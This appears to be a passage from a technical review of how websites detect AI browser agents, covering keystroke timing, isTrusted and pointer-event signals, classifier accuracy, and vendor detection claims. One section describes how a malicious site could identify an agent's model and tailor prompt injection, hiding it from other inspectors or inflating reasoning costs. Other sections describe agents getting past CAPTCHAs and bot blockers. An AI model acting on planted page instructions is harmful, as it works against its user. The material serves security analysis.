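The keystroke timing a page records can differ substantially from the timing set in the harness. Browser Use's code sends a key press through CDP, waits 1 millisecond, sends the release, and waits 18 milliseconds before the next key. The page should record a hold latency of 1 millisecond and an inter-key latency of 18 milliseconds, but Wang and colleagues recorded averages of 10.19 and 5.31 milliseconds, respectively.

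They attribute the difference to buffering in the renderer, the part of the browser that runs the page's code and draws its contents. When a key press arrives, the renderer inserts the character and updates the page. A release that arrives 1 millisecond later has to wait until the renderer is free, so the page records a longer hold and a shorter gap before the next key. Events that the harness sent at separate times can also queue up and reach the page in a burst.

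Late key releases can explain the recorded hold latency but only part of the shortened gap. If every key press is on time and every release is 9.19 milliseconds late, the hold latency is 1 + 9.19 = 10.19 milliseconds, exactly as recorded. The gap shrinks to 18 − 9.19 = 8.81 milliseconds, but the recorded gap was 5.31 milliseconds, which leaves 3.5 milliseconds per character unexplained.

Buffering can shorten the total typing time only if the first keys wait longer than the last ones. For "San Francisco", with 12 gaps between characters, the first key would have to wait about 42 milliseconds longer than the last, which is plausible on a busy page. For a 500-character reply, it would have to wait about 1.7 seconds longer. Bursts should also make the gaps uneven, but the standard deviation of the gaps was only 0.19 milliseconds, which appears to be a within-session figure.

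Buffering probably explains the long hold times, but perhaps not the whole difference. Browser Use might have typed through another part of its code with shorter delays. Researchers could check by logging when the harness sends each key and comparing those times with the page's record. Until then, a website is better off basing its thresholds on recordings than on an agent's source code.

Browser Use also left a sign that doesn't depend on timing. It clears each text field before typing, which fires an extra `input` and `change` event. On the flight form, it produced about twice as many `change` events as the other agents. But the students' counts overlapped with the agents' because the number of changes depends mostly on the form. The extra events therefore help distinguish Browser Use from other agents but are little help in recognizing people.

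### What isTrusted exposes

Every browser event has an `isTrusted` property, which the browser sets and page scripts cannot change. W3C's *Pointer Events* (2026), the web standard for mouse, pen and touch input, calls events constructed by a script "untrusted (synthetic)". Its example code creates a pointer event with a chosen position and device type, then sends it to an element. A script can imitate pen movement this way, but the event's `isTrusted` value will still be false.

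Events that an extension's script creates in the page are also untrusted. Claude's extension probably creates its `change` events this way, in which case a website could recognize them as untrusted. The same would apply to the paste events from Atlas and Comet if a script creates them. FP-Agent has no feature for `isTrusted`, so the published analysis doesn't show whether any of these events are untrusted.

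Input sent through CDP enters the browser's own input system, so the browser creates the event and sets `isTrusted` to true, as it does for operating-system input. `isTrusted` therefore distinguishes events made by a script from those made by the browser, but it can't show whether a person caused them.

Castle examined the code of Comet's built-in extension and found that it sends mouse presses through CDP with the `Input.dispatchMouseEvent` command. Comet's clicks should therefore count as trusted even though an extension requests them.

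Choudhary and colleagues logged `isTrusted` in their Claude sessions and describe the agent's events as trusted. But they also attribute the clicks to `element.click()`, a page-script method that produces untrusted clicks, so the two descriptions can't both be right for the same click. Playwright's normal click command sends mouse input through CDP, which fits the trusted events better.

### Coalesced pointer events

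A second possible trace of injection comes from how browsers combine pointer movements. A basic mouse may report its position 125 times a second and a gaming mouse 1,000 times, while many screens show only 60 frames a second. According to the developer reference *PointerEvent*, browsers merge several updates into one `pointermove` event to save work. A page can recover the original positions with `getCoalescedEvents()`, for example to draw smooth curves. This method is available only in secure contexts, which for most websites means pages loaded over HTTPS.

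On a 60 Hz screen, the basic mouse provides about two positions per frame and the gaming mouse about 17. A harness usually sends one position per command. If commands arrive no faster than one per frame, the browser has nothing to merge, so each list contains one position.

| Source of the movement | `isTrusted` | Positions in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Physical mouse | True | One or more, often several during movement |
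| CDP, one move per frame | True | One |
| CDP, several moves per frame | True | Possibly several |
| Page or extension script | False | None, unless the script supplies a list |

The last row follows from the standard, which gives pointer events created by a script an empty list by default but lets the script fill it. Lauke (2022), an editor of the standard, proposed wording that would require the list to have at least one entry for trusted events.

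The open-source CAPTCHA system FCaptcha uses these lists to look for agents. *FCaptcha v1.12*, an announcement from WebDecoy, the company behind the system, calls coalesced events the strongest modern signal. The system flags a visitor if no list has more than one entry after at least 20 pointer movements. WebDecoy says a real mouse almost never meets this condition, but it gives no data.

FCaptcha might need 20 clicks before this check could flag the agents in FP-Agent, because their pointers jump to each target and produce only one movement per click. The check is better suited to software that draws a path slowly, one point at a time.

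Some people could also meet the condition, because a 125 Hz mouse on a 144 Hz screen provides fewer than one position per frame on average, so the browser rarely has anything to merge. The lists also depend on the browser and operating system, because the standard doesn't define how merging works (W3C, *Pointer Events Working Group update / TPAC 2023*, 2023). A careful test would cover many combinations of mouse, screen and browser.

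### FCaptcha's other input checks

FCaptcha also checks whether changes in the pointer's position match the `movementX` and `movementY` values in pointer events, which give the distance moved since the previous event. With a real mouse, they should agree. WebDecoy reports that injected input often changes the position while leaving both movement values at zero, and FCaptcha flags sessions in which this happens often enough.

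The developers also considered checking for constant pressure, but decided against it because it would have flagged every mouse user. The W3C standard requires a device that can't measure pressure to report 0.5 while a button is down and 0 otherwise, so an ordinary mouse reports a constant 0 whenever it moves with no button pressed.

Another check tests for a connected debugging program. The page writes an error object to the browser's console and attaches code that runs if anything reads one of the object's properties. Either a program connected through CDP or a person with developer tools open may cause the browser to read that property, so WebDecoy gives this check low confidence.

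FCaptcha assigns higher confidence to its detection when the contents of a long text field appear with no key presses and no paste. Playwright's `fill` command and scripts that change the field directly both have this effect. Dictation routinely has it too, although WebDecoy writes, "A human cannot do that."

According to the announcement, the new checks caused no problems with FCaptcha's existing human test data. This is weak reassurance, because those data lack the new measurements and so can't trigger the checks. The developers also wrote tests with human-like examples, which can show that the code follows its rules but not how often it would flag real visitors.

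### Measurements and vendor claims

| Sign | Published evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Method of filling a field | Wang and colleagues' recordings of agents and students; Kang and colleagues' key counts | Methods vary with the harness, and probably the version |
| Inter-key and hold latency | Wang and colleagues' recordings | Only students for comparison |
| Trusted or untrusted events | Web standards; Choudhary and colleagues' logs; Castle's reading of Comet's code | No comparison across agents |
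| One-entry coalesced lists | WebDecoy's account; documentation of the mechanism | No rates for people or agents |
| Position and movement that disagree | WebDecoy's account | No rates for people or agents |
| Console check | WebDecoy's account | No rates, and developer tools can trigger it |

Text entry has by far the best evidence. The browser's rules determine what `isTrusted` can reveal, so they matter more than any experiment. The coalesced-event and movement checks are plausible, but the only support for their accuracy is WebDecoy's own claims. Other researchers could test both checks by adding a few lines to their recording scripts.

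### People whose input looks automated

Password managers are probably the most common source of input that looks like Claude's default method. Many are browser extensions that set a field's value by script and then create events to notify the page. The page records no key presses, and some of the events are untrusted. A website that blocked every visitor with an untrusted event would stop many people from logging in. It might also block visitors because of its own code, since page scripts sometimes create clicks.

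A browser's built-in autofill also inserts complete values without typing, often into several fields at once. A page can identify many of these cases because fields filled by the browser match the CSS pseudo-class `:autofill`. Fields filled by password-manager extensions don't necessarily match it.

People commonly paste verification codes, tracking numbers and replies they wrote elsewhere. If they use the right-click menu, the page records a paste without Ctrl+V, much as it did for Atlas and Comet. FP-Agent may overstate how suspicious pasting is, because the students could invent the traveler and payment details and had little to copy. A paste event would probably be a less useful sign of an agent on a site where customers often paste.

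Dictation can put a whole sentence into a field with no key presses. People are especially likely to dictate long messages, and FCaptcha checks the fields for those messages for text that appears without typing. Phone keyboards cause similar problems because a swipe or a tap on a suggestion can enter a whole word at once.

Very fast, regular keystrokes can come from a physical device. Many barcode scanners act as keyboards and type a product number in a fraction of a second, and some security keys enter one-time passwords the same way. The browser marks these events as trusted, and their timing may be closer to Browser Use's than to a person's.

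Human input through a remote desktop can resemble injected input. The person moves a real mouse, but remote-desktop software recreates each movement on the computer running the browser. If updates arrive no faster than one per frame, the coalesced lists will have only one entry. Network delays can also change the time between keystrokes or make a key seem to stay down longer. WebDecoy lists exemptions for touch and keyboard-only users but doesn't mention remote desktops.

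None of the university experiments reports error rates for these groups. A website can reduce the risk by comparing how a visitor fills different kinds of fields. Someone whose password manager completes the login form will usually still type a search query, while software that sets every value directly will also do so in the search box, the address form and the comment field.

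## How well the signs identify an agent

A website's operator may want to know whether a visitor is an agent or a person, which product the agent is, and which model it runs on. Distinguishing agents from people may be enough for visitor statistics, but a publisher that charges AI companies for access needs to identify the product. Identifying the model is useful mainly to someone who wants to exploit that model's weaknesses. In the 2026 experiments, classifiers trained on behavior were almost perfect at distinguishing agents from people and at identifying the product, and scored about 0.75 at identifying the model. All of these scores come from conditions close to those the classifiers were trained on, and most fell sharply when the task or the website changed.

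### How a tree-based classifier combines the signs

The three university teams got their main results from classifiers built out of decision trees. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about a session's features. For the agents in FP-Agent, the first question might be whether the session contains a paste event. If it does, the next might be whether there were any key presses, which would separate ChatGPT agent's Ctrl+V from the paste events that Atlas fires. If it doesn't, the next might be whether the typical gap between keys is longer than 50 milliseconds, which would separate the students from the agents that type.

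The training program chooses a decision tree's questions by trying different features and thresholds on labeled sessions and keeping those that sort the sessions best. A single tree easily fits chance patterns in the training data, so classifiers combine many trees. XGBoost, which the Davis and Oxford teams used, adds trees one at a time, training each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Extra Trees, which the Amherst team used, builds its trees independently, makes some of the choices at random, and averages the trees' predictions.

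A decision tree will split on anything that separates the training sessions, even if it has nothing to do with agents, such as the laptop that all the human participants shared. It also has no "none of these" label, so it gives a session from an unfamiliar agent one of the labels used in training.

### Near-perfect scores on familiar tasks

Wang and colleagues trained FP-Agent on 80 percent of their sessions and tested it on the other 20 percent. The table gives the F1 scores.

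| Features | Seven agents | Seven agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.7969 | 0.8223 |
| Behavior | 0.9993 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The browser fingerprint did worse because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude's extension all had the same one when they ran on the same Mac. The classifier assigned that fingerprint to Atlas, which the team had tested only on the Mac, and so mislabeled the other two. The problem could be worse on real websites because Claude's extension runs in its user's own browser, where the fingerprint would normally be the same whether Claude or the user is clicking.

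The behavior scores are consistent with a single mistake in about 1,500 test sessions. If the scores weight all eight classes equally, missing one of an agent's roughly 200 sessions lowers the average recall by 0.005/8, to 0.9994. The mistake can't have involved a person, because the test included only about 109 human sessions. Mislabeling one of those would have lowered the average recall to about 0.9989, and labeling an agent as a person would have lowered the average precision to about the same value.

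In MARK, a classifier identified the six agents and the people from behavior alone with 100 percent accuracy. Kang and colleagues cross-validated it over 30 rounds, each time training it on 29 sessions per class and testing it on the remaining one, so that every session served once as test data. They left the traditional crawlers out of this test.

The perfect score may be partly due to the website's design. MARK's features include which of the seven pages a visitor interacted with, and four of the agents had no recorded interactions with the last page. A tree could separate those four from all other visitors just by checking for interactions with that page. That rule would work every time in the experiment but wouldn't help identify agents on any other website.

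### What no errors can show about people

For a website, the most costly mistake is usually to block a customer. FP-Agent's combined classifier made no errors in about 109 human sessions, but that doesn't mean its false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is

(1 − *p*)^109

The test is compatible with any false-positive rate up to about 2.7 percent. At that rate, the classifier would have a 5 percent chance of a perfect score, and 5 percent is the usual cutoff for ruling a value out. At a rate of 1 percent, the chance would be about 1 in 3.

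The sessions were not independent, however, because each of the 56 students took part nine times. A random fifth of the sessions would include about 48 different students. If each student's sessions were so similar that they counted as one, the limit would rise to about 6 percent.

The same students almost certainly appeared in the training data too. The paper mentions an 80–20 split but no step to keep each student's sessions together. If the split was random, the chance that all nine of a given student's sessions landed in the test set is about 1 in 2 million. FP-Agent's score therefore measures how well the classifier handles people whose other sessions it was trained on, and new visitors could be harder to classify.

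MARK is better in this respect because each of its 30 participants contributed one session, so every test session came from someone new to the classifier. A third test, in *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026), also used new people. In this Nankai University study, 12 people, several scripts and three agents shopped on a copy of an online store. One of the agents, Codex Computer Use, works from screenshots. The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on eight of the people and tested them on the other four. All four classifiers correctly identified all 24 human visits.

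The table shows the highest false-positive rate that each result leaves open, using the same 5 percent cutoff.

| Experiment | Human test sessions | People in the test | Limit if sessions are independent | Limit if each person counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP-Agent (Wang and colleagues) | About 109 | About 48 | 2.7% | About 6% |
| MARK (Kang and colleagues) | 30 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li) | 24 | 4 | 11.7% | 53% |

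These are upper limits, and the actual rates may be much lower. The students typed so much more slowly than the agents that a classifier could easily tell them apart from a few typed words, but it would probably be less reliable for a visitor who clicks twice and leaves.

A false-positive rate near the limit would make a detector unusable for blocking. Suppose a shop has 100,000 human visits and 1,000 agent visits a day. With a false-positive rate of 2.7 percent, a detector that caught every agent would also flag 2,700 human visits, so almost three out of four flagged visits would be human. A researcher would need to test about 3,000 independent people without a false positive to bring the upper limit down to 0.1 percent. None of these experiments tested nearly that many people, although a large website could run such a test on its own customers if it had a reliable way to confirm who was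 human.

### A new task lowers the scores

Wang and colleagues also trained FP-Agent on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third. The F1 scores for behavior fell sharply.

| Task left out of training | Behavior | Behavior and browser fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Forum reply | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Many of the features depend on the page as much as on the visitor. The number of `change` events increases with the number of fields in a form, and scroll distances increase with the length of the page. If a classifier is trained only on a search box and a forum thread, its thresholds may be wrong for a long booking form. Claude's extension pressed keys to enter text only on the forum, so a classifier trained without the forum had no examples of that behavior.

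The browser fingerprint seems to restore most of the lost score, and the team describes the remaining loss as negligible. However, the fingerprint could be helping the classifier match each computer to whoever used it in the training tasks. The agents ran on the same few computers in all three tasks, and the students presumably used their own throughout. Such matching would help much less on a public website, where most visitors' computers would not be in the training data.

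The published scores for this test don't separate errors about people from confusion between agents. This matters because mistaking Comet for Atlas may not harm a website. The Nankai result gives some reason to think that, after a change of task, classifiers can still tell people from software more reliably than they can tell products apart. Xu and Li left out one task at a time as well as four of the people, and still no classifier confused a person with software. However, their three tasks all involved buying something from the same store, so they differed less than a forum and a flight form do.

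### Agents and ordinary scripts

The Nankai experiment was the only one of the four to record ordinary browser-automation scripts. These included Playwright and Selenium programs that followed fixed rules, and some built to pass as people or as agents. The classifiers used 40 features, covering the browser, the amount of activity, the type of input, and the order and timing of events.

The best classifier, a random forest, labeled all 600 test visits correctly, and XGBoost made seven mistakes. Two simpler methods each mislabeled more than 45 of the 360 script visits as agents. One of them, logistic regression, made all 47 of its errors on one of three similar tasks, shopping for a wireless mouse.

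The median gap between page requests was 3.2 seconds for agents and 0.4 seconds for scripts. Xu and Li consider this an unreliable sign because a script can easily add delays. A website that tries to admit agents and block scripts would have to expect this, since delays would help scripts pass as agents.

### How soon a website can tell

To stop an agent during a visit, a website has to recognize it from part of the session. Wang and colleagues tested FP-Agent on the first 5 seconds of activity, then the first 10, and so on up to 180. The score leveled off after about 3 minutes with behavior alone, and after about 1 minute with the browser fingerprint added.

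Most of the agents finished their tasks within about 3 minutes, so the behavior classifier needed nearly the whole visit to reach its best score. A shop that relied on it might not be sure a visitor was an agent until the order had gone through. The shop could still hold a suspicious order for review, but a publisher can't take back an article that an agent has already read.

Network features are available sooner, since every visit starts with a request for a page. MARK's classifier used the timing of requests, the HTTP headers and details of the TLS handshake, in which the browser and server set up an encrypted connection. After three requests, when the page had recorded little behavior, the protocol features gave a macro-F1 above 0.6. Request timing scored only around 0.3 at this stage, because it is hard to judge a visitor's usual pace from a few requests.

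Over complete sessions, the network features were much less accurate than behavior, as Kang and colleagues' F1 scores show.

| Features in MARK | F1 |
|---|---|
| Request timing | 0.852 |
| HTTP headers | 0.790 |
| TLS handshake and related connection settings | 0.744 |
| Behavior | 1.000 |
| All four | 1.000 |

Behavior alone reached 1.000, so the combined score can't show whether the network features added anything by the end of a visit. The network features did poorly on the computer-use agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose network traces were almost identical. Gemini's F1 was 0.000 for both headers and TLS, which means the classifier didn't identify a single Gemini session correctly. Claude and ChatGPT scored between about 0.44 and 0.56.

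The classifier identified people well from headers and from TLS features, with F1 scores above 0.95, but all of those people used the research team's laptop. When the team removed the features most likely to reveal the computer or connection, the F1 score for people fell from 0.966 to 0.836 with TLS features and from 0.952 to 0.938 with headers. The classifier may therefore have partly recognized the laptop, and the remaining features could also have reflected it.

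*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports better results without behavioral data. The researchers combined network data, HTTP headers and browser fingerprints, and distinguished all six of their agents from people and from each other. They also found that features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect. The apparent conflict with MARK probably comes from the choice of agents. Network and browser traces mostly describe the software and computer an agent runs on, so they can tell agents apart only when each has its own setup. As in MARK, the human comparison data was narrow, since it came from the researchers' own machines.

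### The test of Cloudflare's free tools

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a widely used defense would stop the seven agents. They turned on both AI-related controls in Cloudflare's free plan and gave each agent the three tasks again. One control lets a publisher block particular AI bots, and the other blocks AI crawlers in general.

Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognized it because it identifies itself. The other six agents completed the tasks, although Cloudflare blocked some of ChatGPT agent's requests. Cloudflare also blocked some requests labeled ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, but these came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, not from the browsers where Claude's extension and Comet were working.

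The paper compares this result with FP-Agent's detection of all seven agents, but the comparison is unequal because FP-Agent had trained on hundreds of sessions from each of those agents on the same website. According to Fayolle and colleagues, the control that blocks AI crawlers relies on lists of user-agent strings and network addresses. A locally run agent in an ordinary browser has no identifying user-agent string or address, so the control has nothing to match. The test is good evidence that a publisher can't keep agents out by switching on the free controls, but it provides little evidence about Cloudflare's paid products.

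A second test supports the same conclusion. Fayolle and colleagues protected test websites with tools including CAPTCHAs, Cloudflare's free products and Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a computational puzzle. An agent succeeded if it submitted a short form with a code taken from the live page. Some agents got past every defense. Computational puzzles do little to stop an agent that uses a real browser, because the browser solves them automatically.

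Both tests predate Precursor, which evaluates behavior over a whole session, so neither result applies to it. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) gives July 13 as the start of Precursor's release to all customers.

### Which model is behind the agent?

Lugoloobi and colleagues gave their classifier the harder problem of choosing among 14 models that all used the same harness. A random guess would be right about 7 percent of the time. The table gives F1 scores on the four task sets for six of the models, followed by the macro-F1 for all 14.

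| Model | 2WikiMultiHopQA | FRAMES | WebShop | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| All 14 models | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The classifier's highest F1 score, the 96% quoted in the paper's summary, was for Seed-2.0-Lite on one task set. The average model was much harder to recognize, and the scores for Claude and Gemini never exceeded about 75%. The scores for individual models are imprecise because each is based on only 75 test sessions, or 38 for DeepShop.

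Each model's F1 score had almost no correlation with its accuracy on the FRAMES questions (*r* = 0.14). Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88 percent of the questions correctly and was fairly hard to identify, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered under 3 percent correctly and was among the easiest. Better models are therefore not consistently easier or harder to recognize. But a weak model that gets lost behaves differently from one that finds the answer, so UI-TARS may still have been easy to identify because it failed in a characteristic way, which a correlation across 14 models wouldn't reveal.

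The macro-F1 also fell steadily as the team added candidate models, from about 0.97 with only two. A public website would face many more than 14 candidates, counting older versions and different reasoning settings. Grouping related models into families raised the scores only slightly, which suggests that most of the mistakes confused models from different families.

Because the Oxford data contain no people, a person whom an earlier detector had wrongly flagged would simply receive the name of some model.

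### A hundred events for a good guess

The Oxford team also tested how many events the classifier needs. These are averages over the four task sets.

| Events observed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.72 |
| Whole session | 0.75 |

Each key press counts as an event, so a hundred events can represent far fewer than a hundred decisions by the model. Typing a 30-character search query accounts for almost a third of those events. This may be why the score barely improved between 10 and 20 events, since many agents start with a search and each extra letter of a query reveals little about which agent is typing.

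The early scores may also underestimate how well a website could identify an agent early in a visit. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained this classifier on whole sessions, so it had learned from end-of-visit totals, such as the number of clicks. A classifier trained on only the first 20 events might do better on them.

### Recognition doesn't carry over to another website

A classifier trained on one website was little use on the other. The table summarizes the macro-F1 scores for all 14 models.

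| Training and test data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Same task set | 0.73 to 0.79 |
| Different task set, same website | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Both task sets from the website, tested on either | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| Wikipedia to Amazon | 0.30 |
| Amazon to Wikipedia | 0.26 |

Scores of 0.26 and 0.30 are still well above guessing, so some of a model's behavior carries over, but not enough to identify a visitor. Website operators who want to recognize models have to collect sessions on their own pages, preferably from several kinds of task.

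Qwen3.5-27B is the most extreme case. The classifier identified it with an F1 above 0.9 when the training and test sessions came from the same set of Wikipedia questions. When it trained on one set and tested on the other, the score fell to 0.02 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. Because the two sets contain similar questions, a change in the setup, such as how quickly the server responded, is a more likely explanation than a change in how the model browses. If so, some of the high scores within a task set may partly reflect conditions on the days the team recorded it. A test on sessions recorded weeks later could settle this.

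### Agents the classifier has never seen

The scores so far come from closed-set tests, in which every test session belongs to a class from the training data. New agents keep appearing, so a website also needs to detect visitors that match none of the known agents.

Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model out of training and tested whether the classifier could tell its sessions from those of the 13 known models. They measured the result with AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen session from the unknown model as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen session from a known one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

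Most of the values were above 0.60, but 0.60 is too low for practical use because a known session would look more unfamiliar than an unknown one 4 times in 10. The best value was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to identify when the classifier had trained on it. When the classifier had not, Seed's values were below 0.5 on three of the four task sets and as low as 0.38 on WebShop, because the classifier tended to assign higher confidence to Seed's sessions than to those of models it had trained on.

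The classifier's trees split sessions at thresholds that separate the known models, and a new model's sessions also fall on one side or the other. If they land far from any threshold, the classifier can be very confident in a wrong label. The Oxford researchers describe reliable recognition of unknown models as an open problem, but they suggest that a website could use even a rough signal to decide which sessions to examine.

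FP-Agent and MARK have no comparable test. Wang and colleagues state that their classifier isn't designed to recognize a new agent as a separate class, but they expect some of the differences between agents and people to carry over to new agents. For most websites, mistaking an unfamiliar agent for another agent would be a minor error, while mistaking it for a person would be a serious one. Anyone could check which error occurs by training a classifier on the students and six of the agents in the public FP-Agent data, then testing it on the seventh agent. An agent whose pointer jumps to each target would probably still be classified as software, but one that moves its pointer along a path and types slowly might well be classified as a person.

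### What a website could do with the answer

Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a malicious website could identify the model behind an agent from its clicks and timing, then tailor an attack to that model. One such attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts text on the page with instructions that the agent's user never gave. An attacker who didn't know the model would have to use a generic injection, which might fail, or try many different ones, which takes more work and is easier to notice.

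Tailoring also helps an attacker hide. If the site shows the malicious text to only one model, a security researcher who inspects the page in person or with another model won't see it. The agent has no direct way to notice the recording, because the script only listens for ordinary page events.

An attack could also raise the user's costs, because certain kinds of page content make a model reason for much longer and the user pays for the extra processing. A website that recognized an expensive model could serve such pages to it and normal ones to everyone else. A site could also refuse particular models or give them misleading information, such as different product descriptions.

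The team showed that agents can be identified but did not demonstrate any of these attacks, so it is uncertain how much an attacker would gain. An agent that reads one page and leaves may not produce enough events for a good guess, and the attacker would first need recordings of the right harness on the same website. But a wrong guess may do the attacker very little harm, because an injection aimed at the wrong model might simply fail, and the attacker could try again with the next visitor.

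Preparing the classifier would also take little money or time. The Oxford team spent $2,890 on its five API models, about 55 cents per session, so 50 sessions of a new model would cost less than $30. Fewer than a third of the training sessions were enough to approach the best scores, and retraining the classifier on all 14 models took about 3 seconds.

Some attackers wouldn't need to identify the model from its behavior. An attacker whose site detects Claude's Chrome extension from the way it fills in a form already knows which company's models to target. In these experiments, recognizing the product was easier than identifying the model.

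## What detection companies have claimed since 2025

Companies that sell bot detection have reported on AI agents since Operator launched in January 2025. They record far more traffic than any university team but usually publish less about their tests. Many of their claims rest on network addresses, user-agent strings or browser attributes, and have little to do with behavior.

### Operator's browser and address in early 2025

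*The New Analytics Blind Spot* (2025), by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, describes one of the first public tests. The agency sent Operator to rarely visited pages on its own website and had it click buttons there. Google Analytics listed the visits as coming from Bing searches, because Operator searched Bing when Seer asked it to find the site without giving the address. Seer compared browser versions, operating systems and user-agent strings, but none reliably separated Operator from ordinary visitors.

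The next day, the detection company CHEQ told Seer that its software had identified the session. Seer, which discloses that CHEQ is a business partner, says the method combined user-agent and operating-system signals with other attributes. CHEQ also searched its older records and found no matching sessions before January 2025. Seer presents this as confirmation that the pattern was unique to Operator.

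The search is good evidence that the pattern didn't match earlier human visitors. It can't rule out a match with other software launched since then, and a single session can't show how many Operator visits CHEQ missed. Seer, which now calls the pattern obsolete, describes it as a Linux system presenting as Chrome. The pattern must have included other details, since people used Chrome on Linux long before 2025.

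In February 2025, Stytch, which sells login and fraud-prevention tools, published a broader comparison. *Detecting AI agent use & abuse* (McGinley-Stempel, 2025) described three agents by their browsers and networks.

| | Operator | Anthropic's computer use | Browserbase's Open Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported browser | Chrome 130 on Linux | Firefox 128 on Ubuntu | Chrome 124 on a Mac |
| Network | Microsoft data center | Perimeter 81 | Amazon data center |
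| Difficulty of detection, according to Stytch | Easy | Harder | Moderate |

Perimeter 81 sells business VPNs, so that entry probably describes the tester's own connection. Stytch found that Anthropic's agent could get past Reddit's defenses when it ran on a local machine, although Reddit blocked the other two. This suggests Reddit was reacting to the network or browser rather than to how an agent clicked. Of the eight large websites in the test, only Reddit and YouTube consistently blocked agents.

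Stytch compares a browser's attributes with those of genuine releases to find browsers that misreport what they are. McGinley-Stempel also writes that agents simulate mouse movements and browse at human speeds, but provides no recordings. The university experiments later found pointer jumps in most of the agents that were examined closely.

CHEQ's review of 2025, which draws on traffic from more than 15,000 brands, found that agents' visits were closer to people's than to ordinary bots' in both length and number of pages. If so, a website can't recognize agents by short visits alone. But CHEQ doesn't give the averages, the number of sessions or the agents' names. Its sample also contains only agents that CHEQ had already recognized. If recognition takes time, the sample will leave out many short visits and make agents look more like people.

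### Five clicks by ChatGPT agent

In *AI Agent Detection*, published in February 2026, HUMAN Security describes a small test in which it asked ChatGPT agent to click five randomly placed boxes and plotted the pointer's path. The plot shows straight lines between the boxes, while a person's path through the same task was messier.

The coordinates that HUMAN printed alongside the plot suggest that the pointer never traveled along those lines. The 24 listed positions include only five distinct points, ignoring a tiny rounding difference. Three of these points appear exactly four times each, which would fit one `mousemove`, `mousedown`, `mouseup` and `click` at each point. Unless HUMAN left out the positions in between, the pointer jumped from point to point, and the plotting software drew the lines. Wang and colleagues recorded the same behavior from ChatGPT agent.

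HUMAN also points out that the positions are multiples of 0.25 pixels. They fit a coarser grid too, with points 1.25 pixels apart.

| Point | Horizontal position | Divided by 1.25 | Vertical position | Minus 0.5, then divided by 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128.75 | 103 | 683 | 546 |
| 2 | 1,120 | 896 | 83 | 66 |
| 3 | 140 | 112 | 689.25 | 551 |
| 4 | 286.25 | 229 | 214.25 | 171 |
| 5 | 960 | 768 | 340.5 | 272 |

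Every division gives a whole number. For random multiples of 0.25, the chance that all five points fit a 1.25-pixel grid, wherever the grid starts, is about 1 in 390,000.

Scaled-down screenshots would explain the grid. ChatGPT agent's browser reported a screen 1,280 pixels wide in the FP-Agent experiment, so screenshots 1,024 pixels wide would give a spacing of exactly 1.25 pixels. The browser's toolbar could account for the extra half pixel in the vertical positions.

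Five clicks are too few to show that the agent always behaved this way. People's clicks may also fall on a fractional grid if they zoom the page or use display scaling, and HUMAN doesn't list the coordinates of the person's clicks. A website could still look for grids whose spacing doesn't fit the zoom level the browser reports.

HUMAN identified two other agents without using behavior. Genspark's user-agent string includes its name, and the agent adds an element called `genspark-float-bar` to every page. Manus uses a browser with a helper extension, which a page can detect by checking for one of the extension's files. Such marks can identify a product precisely, but its developer can remove or rename them in an update.

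According to HUMAN, every agent it analyzed relied on Playwright or the similar tools Selenium and Puppeteer, and most used Playwright. HUMAN doesn't report how many agents or sessions it analyzed, or how often it mistakes a person for an agent.

### Fingerprint's checks need no behavior

In June 2026 Fingerprint, a company that identifies devices for fraud prevention, launched a preview of AI Assistant Detection. The product recognizes ChatGPT and Claude by their network address ranges, and Gemini by DNS records, which link network addresses to domain names. It runs no JavaScript on the page, so it cannot examine pointer, scroll or key events.

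These checks help detect impostors. If a visitor claims to be ChatGPT but connects from an address outside the known range, the claim is probably false. The checks can't identify an undeclared agent, such as Claude's Chrome extension, in a user's own browser.

Fingerprint designed the product mainly for assistants that fetch pages without opening a browser. Its announcement gives ChatGPT agent as an example of this "browserless" traffic, although that agent had a visual browser. The company published no detection rate or false-positive rate with the launch.

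### cside's cursor model

The web-security company cside published some of the most detailed vendor figures in July 2026. Its model, cursor_v2, scores how the pointer moves. The company's *Catching Playwright and browserless bots by how the cursor moves* (2026) compares human pointer movements with those produced by five software methods.

| Source of the movement | Movements tested | Flagged as software |
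|---|---|---|
| Raw Playwright, straight to the target | 500 | 98.2% |
| Smooth Bézier curves | 500 | 99.6% |
| Bézier curves with quantized positions | 500 | 99.6% |
| WindMouse, which imitates the physics of a hand | 499 | 97.0% |
| NaturalMouse, which has a similar aim | 500 | 100% |
| People | 160 | 0% |

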